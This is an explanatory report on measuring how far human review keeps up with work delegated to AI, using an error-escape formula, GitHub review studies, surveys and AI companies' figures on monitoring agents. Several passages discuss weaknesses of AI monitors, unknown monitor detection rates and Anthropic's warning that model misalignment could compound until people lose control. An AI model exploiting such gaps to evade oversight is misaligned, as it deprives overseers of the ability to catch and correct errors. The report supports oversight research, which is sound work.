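# Measuring whether human checking keeps pace with work delegated to AI

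## What is being measured: delegated work, checking and undetected error

Human oversight of AI means that people understand, check and correct the work they delegate to AI systems. Delegated work is work that an AI system carries out and a person or organisation accepts as its own, such as computer code, a data analysis or a decision on an application. Whoever accepts the work is responsible for its mistakes. As AI systems do more of this work, the share that people read can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Measuring oversight means estimating how much delegated work people check, how well they check it and how many mistakes they miss.

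Most of the examples come from software, because software teams record nearly every change. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input. Agents that write software usually submit it as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a contributor proposes a change and the people who maintain the project review it, then either merge it into the shared code or close it. This review is called code review. The pull request also establishes who is accountable, since, as *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) points out, it records who proposed a change and who approved it.

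Reviewers largely choose how closely to read. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's shared code, publishes a minute-by-minute guide to reviewing pull requests written by agents. In the first minute or two, the reviewer looks at the list of files and the size of the change and decides whether the task is narrow or complex, which determines how closely to review the rest. Before reading any application code, the reviewer then checks any edits to the scripts that automatically build and test the project.

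Code review used to keep pace with code writing without anyone planning it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner had early access to one of its models. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote some 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. Eleven days after starting, Sumner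 merged a pull request that added 1,009,272 lines. To read the whole change in those eleven days, a person would have had to read slightly more than one line a second, day and night.

Sumner did have reasons to trust the code. Two other copies of Claude looked for errors in each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Bun's existing test suite, with over a million checks, had to pass on every platform. Sumner also tested whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the new code side by side with the old. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well and tests so thorough that a pass means the program works. Much delegated work has neither, and a market analysis, for example, has no comparable set of automatic checks.

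The rewrite introduced 19 "known regressions", things that had worked before and then broke, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looks the same in both languages but that Rust leaves out of the released version of a program, so the fault never appeared in the version developers use for debugging. Another came from a placeholder number an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. These mistakes got past the AI reviewers, the tests and Sumner's own reading. The 19 are only the regressions somebody later noticed, so the count doesn't show how many others remain. The total may well be small, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, so users could be better off on balance.

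A project like this can go well and still be part of a slow failure, in which harm builds up while reported results look good. For example, a team ships more each month, its tests pass and its error counts stay flat, but unnoticed mistakes collect in work that later work depends on. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), agent labour scales like an industrial process while oversight is limited by human capacity, and the share of work that people can verify drifts towards zero. This can happen even when people are able to understand the work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect volume to overwhelm oversight long before AI output becomes too hard for experts to follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

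### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight terms for the automation of AI research, but they fit any delegated work. An actor has oversight of a process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing outputs for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, oversight achieved is how much it gets, and the oversight gap is the difference. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight, including expertise, labour and monitoring tools.

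Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand rather than setting an absolute level, because people disagree about how much cost and delay a given amount of safety is worth. The gap therefore has no agreed zero point, and evidence that it is widening is easier to find than a figure for its size.

Automation can widen or narrow the gap between the checking that is needed and the capacity to do it. Agents increase the need for checking when they produce more work per hour or make each decision more consequential, and reduce it if they make fewer errors than people do. They add capacity by freeing staff for review and leaving detailed logs. They reduce capacity if a company then cuts its staff, or if staff who no longer do the work themselves lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot problems.

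Organisations may not do all the checking they have the capacity to do. Chan and colleagues mention cost and negligence as reasons, and they note that researchers may spend the time AI frees on building even more capable systems. Developers may also not want to do much checking. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports research in which they ideally wanted to spend only about 7% of their time reviewing code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), shallow review becomes the rational choice, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a study of how to govern AI output where losses are high, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

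Approvals can continue even when checking falls behind. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate G at which decisions arrive for approval with the rate H at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G is at or below H, the reviewer can engage with each decision. Once G passes H, the reviewer has less time for each one. When G far exceeds H, approval is still formally required, but the reviewer relies on proxy signals instead of understanding the decision. A log of approvals would look much the same at every stage, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight.

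### Errors found and errors escaped

Oversight as Chan and colleagues define it has no natural unit. Errors do, and four quantities are enough to connect checking with its results:

- **N**, the number of outputs delegated in a period
- **p**, the error rate: the share of those outputs that contain an error
- **c**, review coverage: the share of outputs that a person checks at all
- **d**, the detection rate: the share of the errors present in checked work that the reviewer finds

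N × p outputs are faulty. Reviewers look at a share c of these and catch a share d of the ones they look at. Therefore:

errors found = N × p × c × d

errors escaped = N × p × (1 − c × d)

The last factor, 1 − c × d, is the escape rate, the share of all errors that get past review and enter use. It depends on coverage and detection only through their product, so careless review of all the work can miss as large a share of errors as careful review of a small part of it.

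Suppose a team accepts 1,000 outputs a month from its agents, and 50 of them (5%) are faulty. Reviewers check 80% of the outputs, including 40 of the faulty ones, and catch the errors in 24 of those 40 (60%). The other 26 faulty outputs go undetected, 16 because a reviewer missed the error and 10 because nobody checked them.

Output then grows eightfold while the reviewers stay the same. Growth on that scale has already happened in places. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged there at more than 80% by May 2026. In the example, the reviewers still check 800 outputs, now 10% of the total, and again find 24 errors, but this time 376 go undetected.

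| | Before growth | After: same care, 10% coverage | After: hurried review, 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (N) | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Faulty outputs (p = 5%) | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| Outputs with a human check | 800 | 800 | 6,400 |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 60% | 7.5% |
| **Errors found** | **24** | **24** | **24** |
| Errors a reviewer saw and missed | 16 | 16 | 296 |
| Errors nobody looked at | 10 | 360 | 80 |
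| **Errors escaped** | **26** | **376** | **376** |
| Escape rate | 52% | 94% | 94% |

The number of errors found has not changed. The number found per hundred reviews has stayed at three, and each review takes as long as before. A manager who watched only the review queue would see a team working as well as before. The only warning in the middle column is the fall in coverage, which is visible only if somebody divides reviews by total output.

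Even that warning can disappear if the team insists on 80% coverage. The last column assumes that the team spreads the same hours over 6,400 outputs and that reviewers with an eighth of the time per output are an eighth as likely to catch an error. Coverage then looks healthy, but 376 errors still go undetected. Reviewers find less than one error per hundred reviews, down from three, and a manager could easily mistake that for an improvement in the AI.

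Review depth, meaning how thoroughly a reviewer examines each checked output, would reveal the change. Teams can approximate it by minutes or comments per thousand lines. Depth matters for single outputs as well as for whole queues, because outputs are getting longer. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of the claims in a document, and finds that a pass becomes less informative as the document grows. If one claim is false, a reviewer who checks ten claims at random will find it half the time in a document of 20 claims, and one time in 20 in a document of 200. Experiments on two collections of fact-checking data supported the model, showing that adding true claims around a fixed number of false ones could make a pass more likely and less informative.

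### Machine checks and better models

Not all checking needs a person. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of work that can get a check when some of the checking is mechanical:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any scale, V is the stock of human checking capacity, κ is the human effort each item needs and G is the number of items. If machines do a fifth of the checking and people can do half of the rest, the checked share is 60%. If the volume then doubles, the share falls to 40%. If machines can do all the checking, the share stays at 100% however much the volume grows. The Bun rewrite was an attempt to get close to full machine checking.

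Gan's share counts an item as checked whether a person or a program did the checking. Review coverage, as defined above, counts only checks by people, so the two figures can diverge. Machine checks also miss errors, possibly more than they appear to. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that a checker with the same weaknesses as the author makes the same mistakes, so the measured share of verified work can hold steady while the true share falls. In the Bun project, Claude wrote the code and other copies of Claude reviewed it. The test suite, which predated the rewrite, was the more independent check.

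As models improve, the error rate p falls, which helps offset the rise in N. But to hold escapes at 26 a month in the example, with 8,000 outputs and 10% coverage, p would have to fall roughly fourteenfold, from 5% to about 0.35%. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the same point about a review agency. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. A lower error rate can also reduce the detection rate, because human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so a detection rate measured last year may no longer hold.

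### Which quantities an organisation can observe

An organisation can count N, and it can count the errors found if reviewers log them. It can observe coverage only imperfectly, because records show approvals and comments, and a reviewer can approve an output without reading it. No record contains p or d. To find them, the organisation would need to know which outputs are faulty, including those nobody opened, and which errors its reviewers missed.

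The observable figures give only the product of two hidden ones, the error rate p and the detection rate d. Errors found divided by outputs checked equals p × d, which before growth is 24 out of 800, or 3%. The error rate could be 3%, with reviewers catching every error in the outputs they check and 6 errors escaping. It could also be 30%, with reviewers catching one error in ten and 276 escaping.

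Records can at least give a lower bound on the number of errors that escape. Checkers can catch at most every error in the work they review, so the number that escape must be at least errors found × (1/c − 1), where c is coverage. This lower bound is 6 before the growth in output and 216 after it, which is reason enough to record coverage. In the hurried-review case, though, it stays at 6 while 376 errors escape.

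These calculations assume that the reviewed outputs are a random sample, but a good reviewer chooses the risky ones. If the 10% of outputs reviewed after the growth contained 40% of the errors, reviewers would find 96 errors and 304 would go undetected. Reviewers who favour short, easy changes would find fewer errors than the formula predicts. The calculations also give every error equal weight and assume at most one error per output.

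A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore scores both, on new cases for which independent judges have settled the right answer. Settling the answer can be difficult. Chan and colleagues find that defects are fairly easy to define in code but much harder to define in scientific papers, where reasonable people disagree. Evaluator agreement is how often independent judges of the same output reach the same verdict, corrected for chance. It limits how precisely anyone can state p or d.

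Review also does more than catch mistakes. Osmani cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. The rest served purposes such as teaching, sharing context and suggesting better approaches. These belong to the half of oversight concerned with understanding, which the formula leaves out.

Errors that checking misses may still be discovered later. Detection lag is the time between when an error is made and when it is discovered, and a long lag makes recent work seem to contain fewer errors than it does. Gan notes that the problems on record reflect how often problems occur, how likely someone is to detect them and how quickly, and whether anyone then takes formal action. A lagging indicator, which counts failures that have already happened, can therefore stay low because errors are rare or because nobody has found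 them yet. A leading indicator measures how well safeguards are working before harm occurs. The detection rate would be a very direct leading indicator if it could be observed.

Estimating p and d requires evidence from outside the ordinary review queue. Planted errors, which are known mistakes put in front of reviewers to see whether they catch them, give an estimate of d. A deep audit, in which experts slowly re-examine work that routine review has already accepted, gives an estimate of the errors still in it. Both take a lot of work. In the example, if the team fixes every error it finds, 2.6% of accepted outputs are faulty before the growth and 4.7% after it. A perfect audit of 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs would find, on average, two or three errors in the first case and four or five in the second. That difference could easily be chance, even though the number of escaped errors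 has risen more than fourteenfold.

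## Platform records and surveys: how much AI work people review

Platform records can give rough figures for how much work people delegate to AI and how much of it they check. The best records come from software development, where GitHub keeps the comments, approvals and dates of each pull request. GitHub does not record whether the reviewer understood the change, so researchers also have to survey people.

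### How much work agents submit

EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) summarises figures from GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). It reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. September's count was 110 million, roughly six times March's. GitHub dates the acceleration to around June and mentions better models, wider use of agent tools and more work running in the cloud, without singling out one cause.

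These figures imply that pull requests of all kinds rose from about 108 million in March to as many as 275 million in September. Pull requests with no detected agent also rose, from about 90 million to perhaps 165 million. Some of this increase is probably AI work that GitHub didn't recognise. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub treats its count of agent use as a minimum. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a separate tracker that samples public pull requests, found signs of an agent on 32.5% of them in data up to 27 September. GitHub's totals generally include private projects, which may explain part of the difference.

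About 87% of agents' pull requests change several files, against 79% of other pull requests, so each one may also take longer to check. These figures show how fast the demand for review is growing, but they don't measure how much review takes place.

### Review coverage in 224 organisations

Bodkin and colleagues measured review in the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests. They were looking for early signs of trouble that could guide comprehension audits, in which staff explain AI-assisted work to an auditor without using AI.

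They counted a merged change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. Reviews by bots did not count. For changes that people had reviewed, they measured review depth as the number of comments attached to particular lines of code per thousand lines changed.

To find AI-assisted changes, they looked for traces the tools leave behind. Some tools sign their work, for example with a line naming Claude Code. Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts. Others work in a separate copy of the code whose name starts with a standard prefix, such as "codex/". By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests carried at least one of these traces, compared with none in the control quarter.

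The 17% is a minimum because some AI use goes undetected. A developer who accepts AI suggestions while typing leaves no trace, and neither does OpenAI's Codex command-line tool in its default settings. Some projects also condense the history of each change when they merge it, which erases the signatures. The group "without detected AI use" therefore contains some AI-written code, so comparing the two groups probably understates the difference between them. The control quarter also includes some AI use, since developers already had chatbots and code completion in early 2024.

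Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one or more quarters. They took this pace as a sign of automation but did not classify what the accounts submitted.

| | No AI use detected | AI use detected | High-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review coverage, January to March 2024 | 77–78% | – | 44–55% |
| Review coverage, June 2026 | 79% | 71% | 20% |
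| Review coverage, June 2026, weighted by contributors | 78% | 78% | 44% |
| Comments per thousand lines, January to March 2024 | 3.96 | – | about 1.8 |
| Comments per thousand lines, June 2026 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.80 |

Review coverage of changes without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout. Coverage of AI-assisted changes was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the calculation weights projects by their number of active contributors. The unweighted figure counts every change equally, so a few projects that merge thousands of AI-assisted changes can dominate it. The weighted figure is closer to the experience of a typical contributor, whose project reviews AI-assisted changes about as often as any others. Estimating how many unreviewed changes enter use requires the unweighted figure, while the weighted one is better for judging whether reviewing habits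 have changed.

Coverage of the high-volume accounts fell the most, from about half in early 2024 to below 30% from February 2026 onward. Among the 332 projects active in every quarter, it fell less, to a median of about 40%. The high-volume accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

Because of this shift in the mix, combined coverage of the three groups fell from about 76% at the start of 2024 to 69% in the second quarter of 2026, even though coverage of the largest group hardly moved. The number of merged changes that no other person had reviewed rose from about 12,000 a quarter to about 45,000, and almost half of the increase came from the high-volume accounts. Part of the growth reflects a larger sample, since the number of projects with at least five pull requests in the quarter rose from 465 to 1,152. Still, an organisation that reported coverage only for its ordinary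 staff would have missed most of the change.

### Why coverage held while comments fell

Review coverage can hold steady while each line gets less attention, because an approval counts the same however long the change is. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% of that level for AI-assisted changes.

In the monthly counts, the average reviewed change at the start of 2024 was 366 lines long and drew 1.45 comments. In June 2026, the average reviewed change without detected AI use was 603 lines long and drew 1.10. Longer changes account for roughly two-thirds of this fall in comments per line, and fewer comments per change account for the rest. The average AI-assisted change in June 2026 drew almost the same number of comments, 1.11, but was 772 lines long. Reviewers seem to give each change a fairly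 fixed amount of attention, so a longer change gets less per line.

Outside the high-volume accounts, reviewers wrote about twice as many line comments in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2024, partly because the sample included more projects. Over the same period, the number of lines in the changes they reviewed more than quadrupled.

Comments per line could fall even if reviewers read as carefully as before. The line counts include generated files and code copied in from elsewhere, which few reviewers would comment on. Programmers may have used AI to remove obvious faults before anyone else saw the change, and AI reviewers may now make some of the comments that people used to make. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", and the data don't support a stronger claim. They also caution that steady figures don't prove that people understand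 the code.

The records contain even less information about approvals without comments. Outside the high-volume accounts, only 20–26% of merged changes received a comment on a specific line, although people had formally reviewed most of them.

The choice of projects also affects the results. Bodkin and colleagues left out organisations whose public code showed almost no trace of AI, because some have tools or policies that hide its use. They could not see private code, where the leading AI companies do most of their work.

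### Who counts as a reviewer

Estimates from other GitHub studies of the share of agents' changes that get no review range from about 12% to 61%. They differ mostly because the studies cover different projects and dates and count different reviewers.

The highest figure comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. In projects where the study also had pull requests written by people, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. In the remaining projects, 74% of the agents' pull requests had none. The 61% figure therefore depends heavily on which projects use agents, and is little evidence of whether reviewers treat agents' work differently.

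Their figures count a review by an AI system as a review. In more than half of the agent pull requests that had a review, every reviewer was an AI. People helped review only 16% of all the agents' changes. In the shared projects, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of those written by other people.

Not all human comments on agents' changes assessed the code. More than a quarter were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test. The rest include technical criticism, but also thanks and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

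Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full pull-request history of 2,860 projects that had merged or considered work from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for changes written by people. Teams that had merged agents' work without review seem to have started reviewing it.

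That result depends on counting the developer who launched the agent as a possible reviewer. Averaged across projects, this developer was the only person involved in reviewing 40.1% of agents' changes, while the author was the only person involved in reviewing 21.5% of changes written by people. Somebody else took part in reviewing 25% of agents' changes and 48% of people's.

The share of agents' changes that had an independent review depends on whether the agent counts as the author. If it does, the developer who launched it counts as an independent reviewer, and the share is about 66%, compared with 48% for people's changes. If the agent is only a tool, the developer was reviewing their own work, and the share is 25%. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible. The developer didn't write the code, so they can look at it afresh. But they did write the instructions, and if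 they misunderstood the problem, they are likely to approve code that solves the wrong one. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a similar concentration, in which greater use of agents did not necessarily spread review across more people.

Teams also review some kinds of agents' work more than others. In projects that merged some changes without review, nobody reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised existing code and 25% of bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates were between 8% and 14% whatever the type of change. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as teams sorting changes by risk. Tests may look harmless because they don't run in the finished product, but tests that nobody has read are not an independent check on code written by the same agent.

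Data that follow the same reviewers over time are less encouraging. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten, over seven months of 2025. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Line comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, though, and the study had no measure of its quality.

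*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for an earlier sign in the wording of comments, but the median comment was only 11 words long, which left little text for measuring effort.

The findings of Agarwal and Yu can both be true, because more changes may get a look from someone while regular reviewers examine each one less closely. Other evidence suggests that reviewers put more work into AI code than into human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or code that needed more fixing.

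### Whether coverage predicts defects

Coverage is worth tracking only if it is related to the errors that go uncaught. The best-known evidence, which predates coding agents, is *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh and colleagues, 2014), a study of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component, the study compared the defects reported after release with how much of the code had been reviewed and how actively reviewers had taken part. It estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects in a component, and low participation with up to five.

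Participation therefore had the stronger link to defects, and it seems to have weakened since. In the public AI projects, coverage held up much better than comments per line. The 2014 result is an association, though, and poorly reviewed components may have had other problems, such as a lack of people who knew them well. People also wrote nearly all of that code, and agents may make different mistakes. A team that skips review only for its safest changes could have low coverage and few defects.

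Researchers can use how often someone later has to repair agents' code as a substitute for a count of its defects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compares follow-up fixes for agents' merged changes with a human baseline. It cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that the modifications are more often corrections than adaptations to new needs. A low repair rate may reflect good code or little scrutiny.

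Merge rates are easier to collect but are a less direct measure of whether human checking keeps pace. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared 3,109 pull requests by who reviewed them. Projects merged 68% of those reviewed only by people and 45% of those reviewed only by AI. People may have chosen to review the more promising pull requests, and a merged change can still contain errors.

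### What people report about their own checking

Surveys can cover understanding, which the logs don't record. The software publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its 2026 report on AI code review, and 325 of them finished the questionnaire. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI review tool and stands to gain if people think human review can't keep up. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results.

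In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as those written by people. If these answers are accurate, much of what respondents call manual review would count fully towards coverage but add little understanding.

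Some 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. A team can use both kinds of review, so this is consistent with the 82%. Reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, according to 68% of respondents.

Only 22% said that their organisations track the defects that reach users, and 24% said that they track no review measures at all. Most of the organisations in the survey would therefore struggle to tell whether a drop in checking was harmless. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, said that most of his company's low-risk changes go out with no human review, but that it records the defects each engineer introduces. This follow-up makes low coverage easier to defend. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person has to review that engineer's work until their record improves.

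Even careful survey respondents may not know the answers. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of 246 real tasks, whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

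The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026 METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, and that AI was probably saving developers time. But it considered the new estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they wanted to use it for. This is another selection problem, since people who come to depend on a tool are less willing to work without it for a comparison.

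The misjudgement matters for surveys of review because someone who is wrong about how long a task took could easily be wrong about how much of a change they read, though METR did not test whether people overestimate how thoroughly they check AI output. Developers also have a reason to overstate how much they review, especially if their managers set targets for it. Comparing survey answers with logs from the same team would be a better test than either source alone.

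Few other jobs keep records as detailed as those of software teams. A doctor, lawyer or public official who accepts an AI draft may leave only a signature, so the evidence on everyday office work relies more on self-reports. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), University of Melbourne researchers working with the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

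Those answers date from around the start of 2025, when fewer people used AI agents. They also don't show how often employees skip checking, because someone who once sent an unchecked email counts the same as someone who does it every day.

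## What AI companies report about their own use of AI in research

The leading AI companies keep most of their code private, so outsiders depend mainly on what the companies publish about themselves. A gap in oversight at these companies could also do unusual damage, because the work they delegate to AI shapes their next AI system. Unlike an error in ordinary software, which affects its users until someone fixes it, an error in the code that trains or tests a model can change how the model behaves, and the company then uses that model to help build its successor.

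Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of this process, that its models occasionally show misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend. It warns that this behaviour could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control of the systems.

### Anthropic's account of June 2026

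Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure includes only lines that reach production and that the company can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. An error in one of these scripts, such as a short analysis script, can change which experiment the company runs next, even if nobody proposes merging it.

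Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The raw count is more useful for oversight, though, because a reviewer has to read every line regardless of its quality.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise implies for research (Kwa, 2026). If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

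Anthropic predicts that human review will limit AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and elsewhere reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" inside the company. This is somewhat reassuring, because a queue forms only if changes have to wait for a person. But a shorter queue could mean either that reviewers had become faster or that the company was asking them to review less.

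Anthropic's checks include an automated reviewer, a copy of Claude that reads proposed changes before they merge and looks for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service, and found that automatically reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is a gain, because the checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, but the rest would still have got through. The test covers only bugs that caused an incident and that somebody then traced, and Anthropic does not report the number of false alarms.

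Anthropic reports that its coding sessions with Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model classified the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session could therefore count as a success if the user didn't notice that the answer was wrong.

### The September measurements

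In September 2026, Anthropic published three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and invited other developers to adopt them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports the reasons for the choice: agents now pass dozens of tasks to other agents, AI could move from collaborating with researchers to making consequential decisions, such as which direction research takes, and computing power, or compute, is among the easiest inputs for an outsider to verify. The figures below come from a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

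| Measure | What it counts | Figures | What an outsider would need to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led research | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development (R&D) that Claude leads | August 2026: Claude led 26%, at least collaborated on more than 90%, and did 0% fully autonomously | A common method, and an independent test of the AI model that does the grading |
| Oversight of agents | Share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor, how fast review happens, and how often the system steps in | August 2026: 100% monitored, 0.002% blocked, about 50 human reviews a week | The monitor's detection rate on known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to get past it |
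| Compute | Share of compute that goes to safety research | 13–20 July 2026: 6% of compute for AI R&D, and 12% of compute for AI-led AI R&D | Published definitions of each category, and a second run of the sorting software on a random sample |

The 100% means that every counted action passed through a monitor, not that a person looked at any of them. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week, so software must do nearly all the monitoring. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would work about five million hours a week. People would then review one case for every 100,000 agent-hours, which is roughly 50 years of full-time work for one person. Even if the average number of agents were a tenth as high, people would review one case per 10,000 agent-hours.

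Of the terms in the escape-rate formula, Anthropic has published the monitor's coverage but not its detection rate. The monitor blocked one action in 50,000, which could mean that agents almost never misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects misbehavior. Park's summary lists the detection rate as something outsiders would need. The measure also concerns agents' conduct on the company's systems, so the monitor would probably not block an agent that followed every rule but produced a wrong analysis.

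*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) provides some outside evidence on how good the monitoring was. The three METR researchers agreed with Anthropic that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

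The compute figures measure priorities more than checking, but they also bear on oversight. Safety research took 6% of the compute for all AI R&D and 12% of the compute for the AI-led part, so Claude led about twice as large a share of safety work, measured by compute, as of AI R&D overall. If that week was typical, the research meant to keep AI systems under control depends more than most on AI-led work.

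### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) measures how much agents work and how often people step in. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. A researcher who did nothing but follow the agents would now have to cover about three hours of their activity every hour.

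Anthropic's ratio is higher. Its economics team studied the company's workforce in October. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that by August, agents worked six hours for each hour worked by the employees who steered them. The two ratios cover different groups of staff and may count agents differently, so they don't show that Anthropic delegates twice as much. Neither ratio measures how much of the work anyone checked.

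OpenAI's data on interventions come closer to answering that question. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, so someone was following those tasks closely enough at some point to correct or redirect the agent. But a person who intervened early may not have checked the result, and nobody intervened in the rest of those tasks. Anthropic reports that its own staff intervene less and less, which could reflect better models or less attention.

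An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success rates. This makes the rates more reliable, but the excluded tasks are probably those where human judgement matters most. For example, a research idea that looks promising when the agent finishes may turn out to be wrong six months later.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Because success varied so much by task, a single company-wide rate of human involvement would reveal little about whether people step in where agents are weak.

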